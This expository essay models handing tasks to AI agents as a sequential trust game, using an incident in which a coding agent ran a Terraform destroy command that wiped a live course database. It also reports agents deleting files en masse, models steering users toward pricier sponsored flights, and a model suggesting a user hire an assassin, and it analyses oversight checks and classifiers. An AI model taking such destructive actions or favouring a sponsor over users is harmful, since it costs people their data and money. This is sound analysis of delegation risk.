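# Delegating Autonomy to AI Agents as a Sequential Trust Problem

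## Handing a task to an AI agent, and the trust game

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions toward a goal a person has set. It can run commands, send messages or make payments, whereas a plain chatbot only replies with text. Anyone who uses an agent has to decide how much autonomy to give it, meaning the range of actions it may take without a person approving each one. More autonomy saves the person time but exposes them to losses that depend on what the agent does next. Economists have studied similar choices between people for decades in laboratory experiments known as trust games, and the same model can describe delegating a task to an AI agent.

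On the evening of 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was moving a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He could have reviewed each command before it ran, but he let the agent run them. He later described the night in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what already exists. That file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform treated the environment as empty and began rebuilding everything. Grigorev noticed an oddly long list of new resources, stopped the agent, told it to delete the duplicates, and went to fetch the old file. The agent unpacked the file, reported that it could not finish the deletion piece by piece, and said it would use Terraform's destroy command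 instead. By then the state file described a different system, the live platform for Grigorev's online courses. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' homework, along with its automatic backups.

Grigorev did not have to work this way. As Nolan (2026) reported in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, users of Claude Code can set when the agent must check back with them, and some prefer fewer stops because stops take time. Anthropic's documentation describes the current options. In Manual mode, the program stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, and shows a permission prompt asking the user to approve that one action. In auto mode, a second AI model, a classifier, reviews the actions instead of the user. A further setting skips nearly all checks. Anthropic made auto mode the default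 for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and Grigorev's was such a change.

Grigorev was delegating. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does which task. It also includes transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, setting roles and boundaries, making the intent clear, and having some means of establishing trust between the parties. This definition describes delegation done well. Grigorev transferred the authority to destroy infrastructure and not much else. He drew no boundary around the live database, and he kept the responsibility ("This incident was my fault," he wrote). Delegation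 in the plain sense needs only the core of the definition, which is handing over a task with the authority to make decisions while doing it. Full autonomy is the extreme case in the paper, where an agent can pursue any sub-goals without explicit checks and permissions.

### The investment game

Most of the trust literature builds on the investment game in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). Two strangers sit in separate rooms with $10 each. The first mover chooses how many of their dollars to send to the second, from none to all ten, and the experimenters triple that amount. The second mover then chooses how much of the tripled sum to send back, and the game ends. The players never learn each other's identities, and the experimenters cannot match names to amounts. Berg and colleagues designed the game so that reputation, contracts and the threat of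 punishment could not explain why anyone sent money.

Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro (2013), in *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*, write the payoffs compactly. If the first mover sends M dollars and the second returns k, with k no larger than 3M, then

- the first mover ends with 10 − M + k,
- the second mover gains 3M − k, on top of the $10 already in hand.

Each dollar sent adds two dollars to the pair's total payoff. The second mover alone decides how much of that gain the first mover gets.

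Players who care only about their own money should send nothing and return nothing. In the original study, however, 30 of the 32 Minnesota undergraduates who moved first sent something, according to the summary in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, part of EconPort's online handbook of experimental economics. The average amount sent was $5.16, and five players sent the full $10. Of the 28 second movers whose partners had sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent. Investments of $5 returned $7.17 on average and investments of $10 returned $10.20, but across all pairs first movers lost about 50 cents on average.

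Berg and colleagues then ran the game with 28 new pairs, who first read a summary of how the earlier 32 had played. The amount sent hardly changed, at $5.36, but the amount returned rose to $6.46, so trusting now earned $1.10 on average. The evidence for that improvement is weak, since the difference in paybacks was significant only at the 10 percent level, but the first result has held up well. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, gathered 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. They found that the amount sent depends significantly on some details of the set-up, including whether the second mover is real or simulated.

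The money sent may not measure trust alone. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that the monetary return to trusting in these games is around zero, which makes sending money a poor investment. Some people may send it because they like being kind, or to follow a norm. In 2004, the economist James Cox proposed separating such motives by comparing the game with versions in which one player has no strategic choice. FORRT's *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat that study, from 2026, with a mixed outcome. For AI agents, this is mostly a reason for caution in applying the laboratory numbers, since a developer who lets an agent act freely on a server is unlikely to be doing so out of generosity.

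The amounts people send are also odd. In *Towards Machines that Trust*, Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023) trained a learning program to play the first mover and worked out what a player interested only in average winnings should do. Suppose the experimenter multiplies transfers by K, and with probability p the second mover returns a fraction α of what arrives, otherwise keeping it all. Each dollar sent then brings back αpK dollars on average. The first mover should send everything if that is more than one dollar and nothing if it is less. With K = 3 and a second mover who returns half of the money half of the time, each dollar brings back 75 cents on average, so the best transfer is zero. In the original experiment, 25 of the 32 first movers sent an amount in between, which suggests hedging, kindness or both.

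### The binary trust game

A simpler version of the trust game gives each player only two choices. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, ran it at Harvard Business School. The first mover, or trustor, can either take a sure outcome of $10 for each player or trust the second mover, the trustee. If the trustor trusts, the trustee chooses between $15 for each player and a split that gives the trustor $8 and the trustee $22. The players are anonymous and play only once.

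Trusting raises the joint total from $20 to $30 whatever the trustee does. Compared with the sure payoff, the trustor gains $5 or loses $2, depending on the trustee's choice. The trustee benefits from being trusted in either case, but can then earn $7 more by taking the larger share.

Backward induction, the standard method for solving sequential games, starts from the last decision and works toward the first. The trustee decides last, and a selfish trustee takes $22 over $15. The trustor, who knows the payoffs and that the trustee is selfish, can therefore rule out the $15 outcome. That leaves a choice between a certain $10 and a certain $8, so the trustor keeps the $10. Both players end up with $10 when both could have had $15. A promise from the trustee would not help, because the trustee would still face the same choice when the time came to keep it. The same reasoning applies to the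 investment game. The second mover does best by keeping everything, whatever the transfer, so a first mover who sees this sends nothing.

The argument requires selfish players who each know the other is selfish, a single round, and no way to enforce an agreement. If any of these conditions fails, trusting can be profitable. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's sessions, participants played a single round anonymously, but not all of them were selfish. Of the 31 trustees, 9 (29 percent) said they would choose the equal split if trusted. The experimenters had chosen the payoffs so that this share would fall near 2 in 7, the point where trusting and not trusting have the same expected payoff in money.

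### The developer as first mover

The developer's choice has the same structure. Four symbols describe the trustor's side: S is the payoff from not delegating, G is the payoff if delegation goes well, L is the payoff if it goes badly, and p is the probability that it goes well.

| Part of the game | Binary trust game | Developer with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| First move | Keep the sure $10, or trust | Approve each command, or let the agent run |
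| Exposure | $2 below the sure thing | Whatever the agent's permissions can reach |
| Second move | Trustee picks the equal split or the larger share | Agent runs commands that do the job or do damage |
| S | $10 | Finished work, minus the hours of doing or checking it |
| G | $15 | Finished work with most of those hours saved |
| L | $8 | Work undone, possibly with other things broken |
| p | Share of trustees who choose the equal split | Chance that the agent acts as the developer needs |

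*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models almost exactly this situation algebraically. A software engineer has a feature to build that is worth r to her. She can build it herself with effort e, which always works, or pay a fee c, smaller than e, to an agent that may fail. In the table's symbols, S is r − e, G is r − c, and L is −c. With invented figures of 100 for the feature, 60 for her effort and 10 for the fee, she gets 40 if she does the work herself, 90 if the agent succeeds, and −10 if it fails.

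That L is rather mild. The engineer in the model loses her fee and the feature she hoped for, while Grigorev lost things he already had. How large L can get depends less on the task than on what else the agent can access while doing it. Grigorev had increased that access himself when he combined the new site's infrastructure with the course platform's, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

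The table covers the trustee in less detail and has no row for what the agent gets. In the laboratory game, the trustee's temptation can be measured. One measure that Bohnet and Zeckhauser describe divides the trustee's extra gain from taking the larger share ($7) by the resulting gap between the two players' payoffs ($14), which gives one half. A coding agent gained nothing obvious by deleting a database, which is one reason to doubt that it is a second player at all. Arghal and colleagues give their agent a commercial motive by having it earn its fee whenever the engineer delegates, whether or not the work succeeds. This also moves the agent's strategic choice to before the engineer delegates, when it reports how confident it is, whereas the laboratory trustee is tempted only afterwards.

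### Where the fit is loose

In the laboratory game, the trustor makes no further move after trusting, but a developer can watch the agent work, interrupt it, and sometimes reverse what it did. Each of these changes the payoffs. Interrupting gives the trustor another move, and undoing a bad action raises L toward S. Tomašev and colleagues treat monitoring and reversibility as basic features of a delegated task. Monitoring can be continuous, periodic or triggered by events, and tasks range from reversible, like drafting an email, to irreversible, like sending one.

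How much this reduces the risk of the first move depends on how fast the agent acts and how well the person understands what it is doing. When Grigorev first interrupted the agent, some duplicate resources already existed. He could later have stopped the destroy command, because the agent announced it, but he let it run because the reasoning sounded right. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an incident in which Claude Code allegedly erased a developer's files at more than 400 a second, too fast for anyone to interrupt. Grigorev's deletion was reversed, but only by luck. AWS staff found a backup that he could not see from his own account, and they restored the database 24 hours after the deletion. He ended up with a day of downtime and a support plan that added about 10 percent to his cloud bill, though for several hours he had reason to think the loss was far larger.

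The safe option is also less certain than the $10 in the game, because approving each command protects developers only if they read and understand the command, and people click through prompts. Developers can also choose settings between approving everything and approving nothing. Claude Code users can let the agent edit files freely but not run most commands, make it write a plan before it changes anything, or forbid particular tools. In this respect, the older investment game is a closer match, because the first player chooses how much to send. Auto mode differs from the game in another way, since a developer who chooses it relies on the classifier's judgment as well as the agent's.

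The chain can be longer still. V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, describe a workflow in which one agent designs a program's architecture and another writes code to fit it. A developer who approved the design without rereading it line by line now depends on the first agent through the second agent's code. A model with one trustor and one trustee can describe each link separately, but not this indirect dependence.

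### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The trust game separates several things that everyday speech calls "trust". V and colleagues take their definition of trust from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman: the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, given what one expects of that party. Trust is an attitude of the trustor, while trustworthiness here means the probability that the trustee, through both ability and aims, acts as the trustor needs. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, uses an older division of perceived trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, and shows why ability is not enough for agents. When an agent sends an email, its user has to judge both whether the email is good and whether the agent should have sent it.

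Reliance is the act of letting an agent's action or output stand. It usually follows trust, but a person can have one without the other. A developer whose new session opens in auto mode by default relies on the classifier without having decided whether to trust it. Another developer, whose employer requires manual approval, may trust the agent completely and still read every command. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) similarly distinguishes a person's belief about an AI system's accuracy from the act of transferring a decision to it. It also describes a classic view in which people weigh their trust in the machine against their confidence in themselves.

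V and colleagues show that reliance alone can greatly change the consequences of a mistake. They compare a code fix that a developer reads before accepting with an identical fix that the agent commits to the project unreviewed. A mistake in the reviewed fix takes up a minute of the developer's attention, while the same mistake in the unreviewed fix may go unnoticed until the software fails in use.

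After February, Grigorev stopped letting agents execute Terraform commands. He now reads every plan and runs every destructive action himself. The agent was no less trustworthy in March than it had been the week before. In the same post announcing the new rules, he said Claude Code had just helped him update the materials for a programming workshop, with "quite a bit of guidance".

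## When the first move pays

A trustor who delegates gets G with probability p and L with probability 1 − p, so delegating is worth pG + (1 − p)L on average. Keeping the task is worth S. Delegating pays when the first amount is larger than the second, and solving that inequality for p gives the delegation threshold:

- p* = (S − L)/(G − L)

The numerator is the difference between the safe option and the bad outcome, and the denominator is the difference between the good outcome and the bad one. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's binary trust game, the trustor risks $2 to gain $5, so p* is 2/(2 + 5) = 2/7, or about 29 percent.

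A coding agent may need a much better record than that. Suppose a developer measures payoffs in minutes of her own time, with doing the job by hand as the baseline (S = 0). An agent that does the job well saves her an hour (G = 60), and one that botches it leaves her with ten hours of repairs (L = −600). With these invented figures, p* = 600/660, or 0.909, so an agent that gets nine jobs in ten right is not quite good enough.

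The threshold p* depends only on the ratio of possible loss to possible gain. If the loss is k times the gain, p* is k/(k + 1), which is 0.5 when the two are equal, 0.909 at ten to one and 0.990 at a hundred to one. The developer can therefore lower the threshold without finding a better agent. If she lets it work on a copy of the database, so that a failure takes one hour to repair instead of ten, the threshold falls to 0.5. The agent that succeeds nine times in ten then saves her 48 minutes per job on average, instead of losing her 6.

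### Trust as a bet

The sociologist James Coleman derived the same threshold, expressed as odds, by treating trust as a bet in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay for a 1981–82 yearbook. A rational person trusts if the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing is greater than the possible loss divided by the possible gain. In the symbols used here, that is p/(1 − p) > (S − L)/(G − S).

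One of Coleman's examples is a manager at the merchant bank Hambros. A Norwegian shipowner telephoned on a Friday afternoon needing £200,000 within half an hour, because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without payment. The manager arranged it in minutes, with no contract. He knew exactly what the bank could lose and roughly what it could gain in future business, but the main unknown was the probability of repayment, p. Coleman concludes that people look for information in order to move their estimate of p well above or below the point of indifference. With coding agents, the size of the possible loss can also be unclear. Grigorev knew roughly how much time he was saving, but he did not know that the state file now described his course platform.

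Coleman also distinguishes three kinds of go-between. An adviser vouches for the trustee and loses only credibility if the advice is wrong, while a guarantor bears the loss. An entrepreneur pools resources from several trustors and places them with others who are expected to produce a gain. A software company may change a customer's estimate of p by recommending an agent, and it changes L if it covers the damage.

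The formula simplifies by assuming that there are only two outcomes, that the trustor decides once, and that p is the best available estimate for the task. It also treats S as certain, although people botch jobs too, and assumes the trustor cares only about the average payoff. Someone who dislikes risk would replace the payoffs with utilities, as Bohnet and Zeckhauser do, and would need a higher p. People do seem to respond to the fraction itself. Bohnet and Zeckhauser cite an experiment by Snijders and Keren in which changing it strongly affected whether people trusted.

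The single number p also doesn't distinguish between the reasons an agent might fail. A mistake and a bad goal affect the threshold equally if they do the same damage. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) separates these reasons by holding an agent's values and reach fixed and examining when better accuracy alone justifies delegation.

### Betrayal and harm to other people

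They may not feel the same. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's hypothesis was that people suffer an additional, non-monetary loss when a trustee betrays them. If b is the size of that loss, it lowers the bad payoff from L to L − b, and the threshold becomes

- p* = (S − L + b)/(G − L + b)

In the binary trust game, if being betrayed felt as bad as losing another $5, the threshold would rise from 2/7 (29 percent) to 7/12 (58 percent). Bohnet and Zeckhauser's subjects demanded better odds when a person decided the outcome than when a random draw did. People might also enjoy having their trust honoured, which would raise G and lower the threshold. The experiment could detect only the net effect.

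The same degree of betrayal aversion matters less when the material loss is already large. If the developer in the example minds betrayal as much as losing an hour, her threshold rises only from 0.909 to 0.917. That would make little difference to whether she gives an agent access to a live database, though the same aversion could easily change her mind about a low-stakes, reversible task.

Harm to other people enters the arithmetic in the same way. Let E be the cost that a failure imposes on third parties, such as the students who could not reach Grigorev's course platform while it was down. Counting that cost, delegation is worthwhile only above

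- p* = (S − L + E)/(G − L + E)

The trustor takes her own loss from a failure, b, into account, but she may ignore the loss to other people, E. Suppose a failure in the developer's case also takes up ten hours of other people's time. Counting everyone's time, delegation is worthwhile only if the agent's chance of success is above 0.952, but she delegates whenever it is above 0.909. If the agent succeeds 93 percent of the time, delegating saves her 13.8 minutes on average, but the group as a whole, including her, loses 28.2 minutes.

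This version of E arises only when the agent fails, but some harms occur even when it succeeds. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point to job applications, which have become so easy to submit that many firms report receiving several times as many as in previous years. Each applicant may be right to use an agent, and the agent may do exactly what the applicant wants, but the extra applications still make hiring harder. Side effects can also be good. In the binary trust game, trusting raises the players' joint total whatever the trustee does, so a trustor who counted both players' money equally would trust at any p.

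Liability could close the gap, because if the trustor has to pay for E, her bad payoff becomes L − E and her threshold rises to the social one. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider making an identified person or company legally accountable for everything a registered agent does. But they say that few legal regimes hold people liable for actions they could not foresee or avoid, and that users are giving agents increasingly general instructions.

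The third party can also be the trustor's employer. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses between doing a task, delegating it unchecked, and delegating it with some checking. In their example, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, who also bears 30 percent of the worker's effort cost.

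Delegating unchecked lowers the chance of success by a tenth, and the worker loses 1.4 units as a result. A worker who is so bad at checking that it isn't worthwhile therefore delegates whenever doing the task by hand takes more than 1.4 units of effort. The employer loses 2.6 units and recovers only 30 percent of the effort saved, so the task would have to take the worker almost 8.7 units of effort before the employer gained, and the maximum in the example is 5. Every worker who delegates unchecked therefore leaves the employer worse off, even though none of them has misjudged the AI.

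### Checking the agent's work

Developers have a middle option, which is to let the agent do the work and check it before it takes effect. Suppose a check costs m, catches a failure with probability q, and returns the trustor to S when it does. A failure that gets past the check still costs L. Delegation with checking is then worth

- pG + (1 − p)[qS + (1 − q)L] − m

Subtracting the value of full autonomy leaves a simple condition. Checking is better than full autonomy only if

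- (1 − p)q(S − L) > m

The left side is the chance that the agent fails and the check catches it, multiplied by the loss avoided. As p approaches 1, that product approaches zero, and eventually no check with a positive cost is worth making. Checking must also be better than keeping the task, which requires

- p > [(1 − q)(S − L) + m]/[(G − S) + (1 − q)(S − L)]

The table shows the developer's average payoff in minutes, where doing the job by hand counts as zero. It assumes a check takes her 15 minutes. The two values of q come from a test by Anthropic, in which people caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89 percent.

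| Chance the agent succeeds | Full autonomy | Checking, q = 0.136 | Checking, q = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −270.0 | −244.2 | −18.0 |
| 0.80 | −72.0 | −70.7 | 19.8 |
| 0.95 | 27.0 | 16.1 | 38.7 |
| 0.99 | 53.4 | 39.2 | 43.7 |

With the weak check, she should never choose the middle option, because it beats full autonomy only when p is below 0.816 and beats doing the job by hand only when p is above 0.922. The strong check is the best of the three options for any p between about 0.643 and 0.972. It makes a mediocre agent usable and is worth using until failures become quite rare.

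In this example, a 15-minute check has to catch at least 27.5 percent of failures to be the best choice at any p. A check that catches 13.6 percent could still be the best choice at some p if it took less than about 7.4 minutes. A classifier is likely to do better on both counts, since it takes little of the developer's time. If the strong check took her one minute instead of 15, it would be the best option for p from 0.532 to 0.998.

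The calculation leaves out the harm done when false alarms stop good work. Checkers can also introduce errors. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which the best order for a chain of decision-makers depends on how likely each is to correct an existing error relative to adding a new one, and those with the highest ratio should decide last. They say that people probably have the highest ratio now, but that further AI progress could reverse the order.

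A good check can mislead anyone deciding whether to remove it, because correcting the agent's failures makes its record look better. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) distinguishes an agent's success rate before correction from its rate after correction, and argues that only the first should determine its authority. Suppose the developer's agent succeeds 80 percent of the time and the strong check catches 89 percent of its failures, which she then fixes by hand. Her records show that 97.8 percent of jobs ended well. If she uses that figure as p, it exceeds the 0.972 threshold, so she drops the check. Her average payoff falls from a gain of 19.8 minutes per job to a loss of 72 minutes.

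A permission prompt is a related middle option that the machine initiates. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that scanned a user's email and could open the calendar or draft an appointment. It estimated the probability that the user wanted this and acted only if acting had the higher expected value, which again produces a threshold. At lower probabilities, it could ask. Horvitz counted needless interruption as a penalty for asking, just as m is a penalty here.

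Horvitz's program made a new estimate for each message, which is better than using one p for everything an agent does. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which a similar rule, letting the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough, came close to the best possible result. The rule works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

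### Formal and real authority

A developer who approves every command makes the final decision, but she may not control what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, base their theory on the difference between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a subordinate investigates possible projects and recommends one, while the superior chooses how much effort to put into investigating them herself. If she learns the payoffs, she picks the project she prefers. If she learns nothing, she approves the recommendation, because she might do worse by choosing blindly. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

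In the checking formula, q roughly measures how much of the developer's formal authority is real. If q is zero, she spends m on approvals that change nothing. Aghion and Tirole show that superiors investigate less when they have too many subordinates or too little time, and a developer running several agents against a deadline has both problems.

The superior in their basic model is sensible to approve proposals unread, because each side's favourite project always benefits the other side. The developer in the example has no such assurance, so she should refuse a command she will not read if p is below 0.909.

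Aghion and Tirole argue that a superior who could keep the right to decide and approve most things anyway may still give it up, mainly to encourage initiative. A subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate, since the effort is less likely to be wasted. The drawback is that the subordinate sometimes picks a project the superior likes less. The gain in initiative is hard to find with an AI agent, whose effort does not obviously depend on having the final say.

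*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that an artificial agent has no interests of its own. Even so, delegation has what economists call a residual loss, the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal (the person delegating) would have made. An agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them without solving the problem. It may also act on a web page that the principal never sees and would have rejected. Wider permissions reduce monitoring costs but increase the residual loss. If the agent has no interests, autonomy can't motivate it as it can a person, so the case for autonomy rests mostly on the time it saves.

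Aghion and Tirole also analyse an arrangement that resembles watching an agent and interrupting it. Under contingent delegation, the subordinate can start without approval, and the superior can stop the project later at some loss. She intervenes only when the damage avoided is greater than that loss. If reversing a failure takes c minutes, catching it leaves the developer with S − c, and the condition for checking becomes (1 − p)q(S − L − c) > m. With c at 300, the strong check is better than full autonomy only while p is below 0.944, instead of 0.972. If the action is irreversible, only a check beforehand can help.

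Real authority may also matter for liability. Aghion and Tirole report growing support among legal specialists for holding parent companies and directors more liable when they oversee fewer activities, since they have more control over each. Applied to AI agents, this rule would make a person supervising one agent more liable than a person supervising fifty. That would be fairer to the second person, but it would also encourage people to supervise more agents less closely.

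### The effect on human effort

So far q has been fixed. In practice, it depends on how hard someone looks, which may depend on how good the agent is. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to an organisation that can give the final decision to an employee or to an AI. The AI sometimes finds the organisation's best option and sometimes finds nothing. When the AI has the final say, the employee's search matters only if the AI finds nothing, so the employee puts in less effort. The employee's effort also falls as the AI improves, even if the employee keeps the final say.

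The drop can outweigh the benefit of the AI. In a simple version of the model, where the employee's aims are identical to the organisation's, the employee's chance of finding the best option equals the AI's chance of failing to find it. The employee always succeeds without an AI, but only half the time with an AI that itself succeeds half the time. Together they find the best option three times in four, so the organisation is worse off even though the AI is free. Only a perfect AI would restore the original success rate.

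Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation might deliberately limit an AI's reliability to keep people alert. When the employee has the final say, the organisation might even prefer an AI whose suggestions the employee dislikes, because the employee will then work harder to avoid them. If effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality, the organisation benefits from a better AI, as one would ordinarily expect.

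These results should be applied with care to a trustor who works alone, because the model doesn't count the employee's effort against the organisation's gain, whereas a developer has to count her own. If she checks less carefully because her agent has improved, the time she saves is a gain, but she can still lose overall by relaxing too much. For example, if the agent's success rate rises from 0.80 to 0.90 while her catch rate falls from 0.89 to 0.50, and each check still takes 15 minutes, her average gain falls from 19.8 minutes per job to 9.

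Huang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with data on clinicians reading chest X-rays. One clinician working alone matched the expert labels on all 14 conditions in 44.7 percent of 38 cases. The AI alone matched them in 36.8 percent, and the clinician with the AI's output matched them in 39.5 percent, in about a third less time. Fitted to the model, these figures imply that the clinician caught only 9 percent of the AI's errors. This example covers one clinician and few cases, and Huang and colleagues use it to show how to estimate their model, not to test it.

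In this model, a more capable AI can make a worker's output less valuable to the employer, because workers who are poor at checking the AI's output may be tempted to stop doing the task themselves. Rewarding successful outcomes has mixed effects across workers. If the employer can observe checking and pays for it directly, more workers check what they delegate, and fewer workers leave the employer worse off than before the AI arrived.

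## Whether an AI agent is a second player at all

The delegation threshold works for anything that succeeds with probability p, whether that is a business partner, a program or a coin. The trust game assumes more, and a sceptic can object that an AI agent does not fit it:

- The game needs a trustee who has payoffs of their own and makes a choice after the trustor has moved.
- An AI agent has no payoffs, since no outcome is better or worse for it.
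- It makes no choice either, since its training and instructions determine what it does.
- Delegating to it is therefore a bet on a machine, which can fail but cannot betray anyone or return a kindness.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues on philosophical grounds that AI can be relied on but not trusted. He compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do what they are trusted to do. The affective account adds that they must act out of goodwill toward the trustor. The normative account requires a commitment to the trustor, and someone to blame if it is broken. AI satisfies only the rational account, which Ryan considers a description of reliance. He points out that people are disappointed when a lift is out of order or their dog tears up the couch, but that it would be odd for them to feel betrayed.

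Ryan also borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but they do not trust him, so he cannot betray them. Economists are less strict, and the trustee in their theory may be this sort of person, who behaves well only when it benefits him.

Some philosophers also allow trust in things without minds, and Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, describes several of their accounts. Nguyen defines trust as relying on something without stopping to ask whether it is reliable, so people can trust a rope. By that definition, a developer trusts her agent when she clicks through its permission prompts instead of reading every command. Nickel says that people trust a system when they give it discretion over something valuable and expect it to do its job, but that they should blame its designer if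 it fails. Viehoff adds that if people cannot trust AI systems, it is also harder for them to say that they distrust one.

This dispute has lasted for years. *Keep Trusting* quotes Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the EU's ethics guidelines, who in 2019 called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Ferrario (2025) finds it "somewhat disheartening" that the discussion is still going on. Much of it is about what the word "trust" means, but whether delegation has the structure of a trust game depends on the payoffs and the choice.

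### What the payoffs are for

A trustor uses the trustee's payoffs to predict what the trustee will do. If she already knew how often trustees in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game chose the equal split, she wouldn't need the payoffs and could compare that frequency with her threshold. Maria Rosaria Taddeo's notion of "e-trust" between programs, which Giubilini discusses, works in the same way. One program divides another's successful actions by its total actions and trusts it if the result is above a set value.

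Knowing the trustee's payoffs helps the trustor predict how the trustee will respond when circumstances change. If the larger share that the trustee could take rose from $22 to $40, the trustor should expect fewer equal splits, whereas the odds of a lottery do not depend on what anybody gains from the draw. An AI agent therefore resembles a trustee to the extent that its behaviour follows some goal.

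Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, argue that it does. Training makes an AI system act as though it were maximising preferences of its own, which may differ from the user's. This does not require it to feel anything. In their model, a user consults an AI system and then acts. The payoffs are

- u(a, ω) − c(τ) for the user,
- v(τ, ω) for the AI system.

Here a is the user's actions, ω the true state of the world, τ the conversation transcript, and c(τ) its cost to the user. The system's payoff, v, does not include a, so it does not depend on what the user does next or how that turns out for her, and the system can score well on advice that leaves her no better off.

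The user in this model also keeps a veto over every action that affects her payoff. That describes a developer who approves each command, but not one who has given her agent full autonomy. Immorlica and colleagues leave agents whose actions the user can't veto to future extensions of the model.

Hadfield and Koh are more cautious. They note that developers build AI agents by optimisation, which suits economic models, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Some experiments find that language models choose as if they were maximising expected utility, while other work disputes that their preferences are stable. In one case that Hadfield and Koh cite, a model trained to write insecure code also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin, although nobody had trained it to do that.

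Economists usually treat a payoff as a summary of what a player will choose. On that view, goal-directed behaviour is enough to make an AI agent a trustee, even if nothing matters to it. The practical difficulty is that a user knows far less about an agent's goals than Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trustors knew about the trustee's payoffs, which were given in dollars.

Betrayal also remains in the model when the agent has no feelings. The trustor bears the betrayal cost, b, so it belongs in her threshold if she feels betrayed, even if Ryan would say she has no reason to. Only experiments can show whether people feel betrayed by machines, or how AI systems treat people who trust them.

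### What counts as a choice

Ryan discusses an example from the philosopher Herman Tavani, in which a robot chauffeur refuses to drive through a red light on the way to a hospital. Tavani says it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its software left it no freedom to do otherwise. But a selfish trustee in the trust game has no more freedom than that, since the payoffs determine what they will do. The game only requires the outcome to depend on something the trustee selects after the trustor has moved. Grigorev's agent met this condition when it could not finish deleting resources piece by piece and switched to the destroy command, a change of approach that a lottery draw cannot make.

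*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested which of two flights 23 AI models would recommend when acting as booking assistants. The company's instructions encouraged the models to favour sponsoring airlines but did not require it, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the models recommended it more than half the time. Under the same instructions, Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. These models date from late 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

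The models also responded to who was asking. On average, they recommended the expensive flight 64.1 percent of the time to users who seemed well off and 48.6 percent of the time to users who seemed poor. To find out what drove the recommendations, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the commission rate, and estimated the log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight as

- α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ

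where cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The weight on the user's interests is β, the weight on the company's is γ, and α is a general leaning toward the sponsored flight. Most models leaned toward the sponsor and also took the user's costs into account. They responded less consistently to the size of the commission, perhaps because some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that there was little room for an increase.

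The models look more like trustees than lotteries. However, they were not simply maximising the company's profit, and they favoured particular airlines only because the company told them to.

### The company behind the agent

When an AI agent favours a sponsor, the commission goes to the company running the agent, which suggests that the company is the real trustee. Ryan takes this view of eBay, arguing that users rely on its website and algorithms but trust the company. People also seem to care who is behind a machine. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, an online experiment with 1,198 participants, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis found that people showed more concern for a machine's payoff when they knew a human would receive it.

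A company has payoffs in dollars and employs people who decide how to earn them. Unlike the laboratory trustee, it makes many of those decisions before the user delegates, when it trains the agent and writes its instructions. This timing matters little if the user cannot see the decisions, because she delegates without knowing them either way.

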